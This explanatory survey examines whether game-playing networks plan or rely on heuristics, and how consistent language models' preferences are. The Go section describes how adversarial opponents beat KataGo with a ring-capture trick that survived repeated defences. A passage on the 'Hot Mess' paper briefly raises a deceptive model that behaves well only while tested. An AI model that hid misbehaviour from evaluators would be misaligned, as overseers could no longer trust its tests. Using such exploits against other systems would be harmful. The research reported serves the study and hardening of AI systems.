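Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The machine with the table has a world model in that broad sense, but not in the narrower sense of something an agent uses to compare plans before it acts. An observer could not tell this from the machine's choices alone. To find out whether a trained network uses a model in the narrower sense, researchers have to look for the model inside the network, change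 it and see whether the network's choices change to match.

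## Networks that play games: planning or stored rules

Board games suit this kind of inspection because best play has an exact definition. In chess, a position is won for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It is lost if the player is checkmated, or if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. All other positions are draws. Someone with unlimited time could work backwards from finished games and label every position. No player, whatever their method, can do better than the label against a perfect opponent. But chess has far too many positions for anyone to finish the calculation, so real players need a method that takes less computation.

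### Search and learned judgement

AlphaZero combines a small part of this calculation with a neural network's guesses. The network has a policy output, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value output, which estimates who will win. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the same design in Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero:

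1. From the current position, the program follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It favours moves that the policy output rates as probable or that have had good results so far.
2. The value output estimates the result from the new position.
3. The program adds this estimate to the running average for every move in the line.
4. After a set number of repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

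Suppose the value output gives White a 70 percent chance of winning after move A and 60 percent after move B. Black has two replies to A, which leave White with a 90 or 20 percent chance, and two replies to B, which leave White with 65 or 55 percent. If Black replies well, White's chance is only 20 percent after A but 55 percent after B. As the search continues, it visits Black's stronger replies more and more often, so A's average value falls and the program switches to B.

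The search's comparison of moves by their consequences corresponds to the ideal. With unlimited time, the search would follow every line to the end of the game and wouldn't need estimates. The network's outputs are heuristics. Training moves the policy output towards the share of visits each move received in the search, and the value output towards the game's final result. The network therefore gradually stores some of what the search found.

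Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured what each part contributes by making programs play one another:

| | Policy output alone | Value output alone | Both, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

These are Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. Search made both programs much stronger, but Leela's value output alone nearly matched AlphaZero with search.

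### Strong chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues also tested how well a network could play chess by judgement alone, without search. They used Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search, to rate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, and trained a network on these 15.3 billion ratings. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest rating.

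The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network can't have solved most of them by recalling positions. It was weaker against other programs, with a rating of 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

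When the network was winning easily, several moves could tie for the top rating. It had no record of which winning line it had been following, so it sometimes switched between lines and could end up with a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

This is strong evidence that a player can play very well without a search procedure outside its network. But the network has many layers of calculation, and something like a search might happen inside them, which playing strength alone can't confirm or rule out.

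### Looking ahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network with the outer search switched off. The network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each of its 15 layers updates these lists. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

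The researchers had three kinds of evidence that it does:

- They made a small change to each puzzle that altered the best move, ran the network on both versions, and copied one square's numbers from the altered run into the original. Copying the square where the third move lands, such as h4, reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a fall from 50 to 13 percent. For the most influential of the 61 squares not otherwise involved, the equivalent fall was from 50 to 37 percent.
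- One part of the network often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Deleting the single number that controls this link, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- A simple statistical model, or probe, could read the third move from the network's numbers with 92 percent accuracy.

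A rule that selected knight sacrifices by how they look would have little use for information about a later rook move. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore good, but only for these puzzles, which the researchers selected because they seemed to require it. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that it considers several lines of play, but this look-ahead varied greatly from one position to another.

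The network may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, though they were somewhat weaker. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

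Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safety, which would be sensible in most games. When they altered the network's numbers to make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved. Leela's full search also finds the missing moves, given enough time. So the network contains both a form of planning and a habit that can override it, and finding a planning mechanism isn't enough to predict what it will do.

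Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar mixture when they split a Leela network's calculations into simpler parts. Some parts responded to the squares a bishop could reach, and others to threats of checkmate. The calculations for alternative moves ran largely in parallel. In one position, White could give checkmate in one move with the queen, which even a single step of reliable look-ahead would have found. The network gave that move only 28.8 percent, and gave a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Lin and colleagues traced the error to a part of the calculation that gave too much weight to defence.

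### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of planning in a network without a built-in planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned only from rewards. It had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, but its network repeats its calculations several times before each move.

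The researchers first trained probes to predict, from the network's numbers for a square, which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. These probes did much better than similar ones that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first attempt hit an obstacle. They also became more accurate predictions of the agent's later moves when the researchers made it wait five steps before acting.

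A probe might still pick up information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues altered the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern of numbers for "never" at the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the direction of the long route at the start of that route. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer, when the change concerned its own path. Changes to a box's path succeeded in 56 to 81 percent of attempts. Adding random patterns of similar size worked at most about a third of the time on average.

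In this experiment, changing a prediction inside the network produced a matching change in behaviour. This is close to the test that the theorems about competent agents did not provide. The agent therefore has a world model in the narrower sense described earlier, at least for this game.

### How local rules make a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. The network has 96 grids of numbers, and 59 of them record planned routes. In a grid assigned to "right", for example, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will move right from there. Wiping the memory of these 59 grids at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent.

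The network builds its routes from a few local rules:

- Start a short piece of route beside each box and each target.
- Extend each piece by one square in the same direction, or turn if the way ahead is blocked.
- Put negative numbers at walls and other obstacles. The rule that extends a route also carries these numbers back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets another route grow.
- Where two routes conflict, let the stronger one suppress the weaker.

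No single rule contains a plan, but together the rules carry out something like a search from both ends. Many local rules can therefore add up to a general structure. In column addition, for example, a child who knows the 100 sums of two single digits, and how to carry, can add numbers of any length because these rules can use one another's results. If the child had instead memorised all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they would know many more facts but couldn't add 300 and 400.

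The Sokoban rules pass a similar test after an adjustment. The network was trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strength of its rules for extending routes by 1.4. However, Sokoban is a favourable case, because what happens on a square depends only on its neighbours, and the network's wiring follows the same grid. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

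### An Othello board or a bag of heuristics

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Using probes, they could still recover the positions of the discs from the network's internal numbers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. A test that matched the models' internal features to the board reached up to 99 percent accuracy.

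Other researchers have found that the network gets its results from many narrow rules. For example, one rule might be that if someone has just played on c4, d4 holds an enemy disc and e4 a friendly one, then the disc on d4 flips. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite a 2024 analysis that described the network's calculations as "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that the network relies on both a world model, which explains only part of its behaviour, and brittle heuristics.

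The training games make a large difference. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested two Othello networks by replacing expected moves with other legal ones. The network trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Champions rarely make strange moves, so the second network could do well in training with rules that work only in sensible positions.

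Vafa and colleagues gave Othello networks new tasks in which the correct answer depended only on the board. Different sequences of moves can produce the same board, so a network that relied on the board should give the same answer for all of them. Earlier training on Othello did not make a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, more consistent in this way. The trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Four other types of network became more consistent, but all five types became worse at giving different answers for different boards.

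When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but its incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had kept the distinctions that mattered for its original task.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in solar systems simulated using Newton's law of gravity. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error). The researchers then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had already learned this law should have needed few examples.

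The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a different, meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the formula included the cosine of a cosine of a mass but not distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a set of rules for particular cases instead of one law.

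In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

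What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it received. When it received the last 100, its numbers encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse, which Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits, almost perfectly and the force less well. When it received only the last two, they encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because together they show where the planet is and how it is moving.

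The version with the longer view made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of noise. Training a network to predict well therefore doesn't always lead it to the deepest law, and a network without Newton's law may have another correct description of the same orbits. But Newton's law also works for a planet that passes close to a second star, where an ellipse doesn't help. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the test in which the network had to learn forces from a few examples, so they showed that the network held the right information, but not that it could apply that information to a new task.

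### Telling the two apart

Researchers could test whether a network uses a general model or many special rules by changing one fact inside it and checking whether all the consequences follow, in situations unlike those in training. In Othello, they could change the network's record of a single disc from black to white on a board that sensible play would never reach. If the network uses a general model, its predictions should change correctly along every line through that disc, whereas if it has separate rules for familiar patterns, only some of them should change.

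Researchers can also search for the worst cases deliberately. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a test in which an opponent always picks the legal move most likely to make the network reply with an illegal one. A single illegal reply would show that the network's model of the game is incomplete, but not that the network has no model.

### The Go programs that lost to strange positions

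Researchers had already searched for worst cases in Go programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo without being good at Go. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The opponent's main trick was to get KataGo to build a ring around a small group of enemy stones, and then to surround the ring and capture it. KataGo failed to defend the ring until it was too late. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help.

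KataGo, like AlphaZero, combines search with a network's learned evaluations. Search can correct a mistaken evaluation only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. If the network rates the ring as safe until just before its capture, a search that stops before that point will also miss the danger.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Each time, they trained new opponents against the defended program:

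- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trick to its training. The defended program stopped losing to the original opponent, but a new one beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers put another version through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42 percent of games at the same level of search.
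- They replaced the type of network that KataGo uses with a transformer, and the trick still worked.

More search helped against some attacks. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, one new opponent beat the version from the second defence in 81 percent of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, but in 4 percent when it searched 4,096.

Amateurs easily learn to recognise a ring in danger, whatever its size or shape, but the defended programs seemed to learn only about particular rings, and they kept losing to new variations. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They tested KataGo networks only up to May 2024, so their results don't show whether later Go programs have the same weakness.

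## How consistent the preferences of language models are

KataGo was trained for one aim, winning at Go, though it pursues that aim badly from strange positions. Language models have no such built-in aim. Developers train them to predict text, then usually train them further to give answers that people rate highly. Nobody programs their choices to be consistent, so they offer a direct test of the convergence claim. If that claim is right, more capable models should choose more consistently.

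Researchers have measured several properties that they call consistency. Suppose a language model books travel. Its answers are consistent if it ranks flights the same way however the question is worded. Its actions are consistent over time if the same request leads to equivalent trips on different days. It pursues one goal if all its actions serve a single end, such as saving money. A model could rank flights consistently in a questionnaire but ignore that ranking when it books, and a program that always books the first flight listed acts consistently without ranking anything.

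The utility axioms require consistent answers. They also imply consistent action while the agent's circumstances and information stay the same, except between options it values equally. They don't imply a single goal in the everyday sense, since a utility function can weigh price, comfort and sleep on one scale. Showing that real models will come to satisfy the axioms takes a further argument, such as Grace's about the pressure to remove inconsistencies that leave an agent worse off.

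### Kayaks and asteroids

Early tests measured rationality as a set of skills. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divided the economic theory of rational decision-making into many small elements and scored 14 language models on them. A model might do well on such a test because its training data included material on decision theory, even if its own choices are inconsistent.

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and presented each pair in both orders.

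They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. It gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because the choices fluctuate. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve quantity falls below z. If three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the first over the second 84 percent of the time, the second over the third 84 percent, and the first over the third 98 percent. Choices that run in a circle can't fit this pattern.

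Mazeika and colleagues found several trends as models became larger or scored better on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge:

- The fitted utilities predicted the models' choices more accurately.
- The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 percent in the largest models. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle one time in four.
- The value that models placed on a lottery came closer to the average value of its prizes. This held even when they had to work out the odds themselves, as with an election. In that case the correlation between exam score and error was −0.68.
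- In free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

The lottery result resembles Yudkowsky's prediction that large trained networks would weigh outcomes by value and likelihood. Mazeika and colleagues also used probes to read the utilities from the models' internal numbers, more accurately in larger models. But unlike Bush and colleagues in their work on the Sokoban agent, they didn't alter those numbers to see whether the choices changed.

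Later results also show that a utility scale fits a model's choices well. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports that a single utility scale for 144 scenarios correctly predicted 92.79 percent of GPT-5.1's 10,296 pairwise choices.

This is evidence for the convergence claim, but it has two weaknesses. Many of the comparisons are easy, and ranking a kayak above an asteroid strike doesn't require refined values. The models' utilities also grew more alike with size, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. If so, the models may have learned a consistent ranking from human writing, without any pressure to avoid losses.

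### Order, wording and format

Critics suspected that the questions were creating the preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raised this doubt about models' cultural values, suggesting that surveys may measure their own design instead of a stable property of the model.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They repeated their questions to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options and in the middle of long programming tasks, and the utilities stayed highly correlated. They also found that models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for, which they interpreted as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to pick something. They averaged over both orders of the options, which turns such answers into a fifty-fifty split, and the fitted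 utilities then predicted new choices better.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, such as disloyalty or physical harm, at six levels of severity. To test what averaging can hide, the researchers analysed each level and each order of presentation separately, which gave 60 sets of choices. The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 60 percent of the sets, compared with about one in 400 if the choices were random. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases.

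When Wasson and colleagues averaged the results across all the sets, four of the five models appeared to have neat and very similar rankings. These did not match the rankings from any single set, and the researchers call them an artefact of averaging.

The two accounts are partly compatible. If three items are always presented as A or B, A or C, and B or C, a model that always picks the first option will seem to rank them A, B, C, and reversing every pair will reverse the ranking. Averaging over both orders removes this false preference. Wasson and colleagues found two near-complete reversals of this kind in the Grok model. Their result is still a problem for anyone predicting a particular decision, because the options then appear in only one order. They read each choice from the model's first word, before any reasoning, and counted even one swap between neighbouring items as a changed ranking.

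Order and wording don't explain every cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models that anyone can download and found significant inconsistencies even when they held the wording and order fixed. In dilemmas about a runaway car, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

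They suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent by itself. If it ranks the options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The rankings resemble the members of Wentworth's committees, but they needn't represent competing values, because some models' answers to a factual question, which city has more people, also took several rankings to describe.

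Models can also give inconsistent answers when the answer format changes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's tastes. If a model says this person would pay $300 for one flight and $400 for another, it should also say that the two are equally attractive when the second costs $100 more. The researchers found large and persistent disagreements between the two kinds of answer, so no single dollar scale fitted both. These inconsistencies are in the models' judgements about someone else's preferences, and may differ from inconsistencies in their own.

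### Capability and consistency since 2025

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. When the researchers left out models that strongly tended to choose by position, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for these questions and was only −0.25 for tasks from various occupations. The latter could easily be chance.

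Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a preference cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit the model. But part of the trend may come from capable models losing a crude habit, which is a smaller change than acquiring a unified set of values.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenged the trend directly. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, every one slightly better than the last. A model that prefers the fourth version to a kayak shouldn't prefer the kayak to the fifth. They compared 100 such ladders with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often a model's preference for the ladder never fell as the versions improved. The average was 59.5 percent, although the models picked the better version 97.3 percent of the time when they compared two versions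 directly. In the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was not the most consistent:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning, or working through the question before answering, made all three of these models more consistent but made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, scored 60 percent without reasoning.

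The test is strict in that a single changed answer out of 20 can make a ladder fail, but lenient in that a model passes if its answers don't respond to the improvements at all. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, at 80.1 percent, but whose preferences changed little from one version to the next. The results are good evidence that consistency doesn't rise automatically with size, but weaker evidence about how coherent any one model is.

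Tests of economic rationality also give mixed results. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose among investments described by their average return and risk. The models scored at or near the maximum for transitivity and for preferring an investment with both a higher return and lower risk. They scored lowest when only an option's position changed or when a third, clearly inferior investment was added. Like the decoy flowers offered to hummingbirds, the inferior investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, but it rarely reversed the preference unless the two were nearly equal in value.

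The most capable models in these studies were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't show whether the trend continues in the strongest models of late 2026.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model with stable preferences might still act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether AI systems fail by reliably producing the wrong result or by behaving unpredictably. They gave each model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided its error into bias (consistent error) and variance (differences between attempts). They defined "error-incoherence" as the share of error that comes from variance.

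Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, even though their average accuracy was similar.

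The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards a target. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what the target was faster than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

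Critics objected to the measure. Its behaviour is easy to see with a single software test that a model either passes (1) or fails (0):

| Failure rate | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The measure in Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper rates a model that nearly always succeeds as highly "incoherent" and one that always fails as perfectly coherent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this point and adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies what the rock was trained to do.

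The same critic complained that the study assumes models don't deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive model would consistently produce an unwanted result, which counts as bias. That fits the definition of bias, but tests wouldn't reveal it in a model that behaved well whenever researchers tested it.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that sorting questions by length of reasoning doesn't show why incoherence rises. The comparison of attempts at the same question partly answers this objection. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that it groups together failures that have different causes and remedies.

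The finding about long tasks is therefore better supported than the forecast about advanced AI. The finding also provides little evidence about preferences, because a model may aim for the right answer to a physics question on every attempt and still make a different mistake each time.

### Do preferred outcomes motivate models?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes works like a set of goals. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4 percent of new choices correctly. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in its own ranking.

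Judges who didn't know which outcome the prompt had promised preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because when the prompt directly appealed for effort, their work won 76.8 percent of comparisons with work from the ordinary prompt. They also didn't simply ignore the promised outcomes. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work done when the prompt named no outcome.

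This is strong evidence that consistent answers don't prove a model is pursuing the outcomes it ranks highly. But each task produced one short piece of writing, and the model could affect the promised outcome only by winning an imaginary competition. An agent that works for days with money and tools has more direct ways to bring about what it prefers, and this experiment doesn't test whether it would use them.
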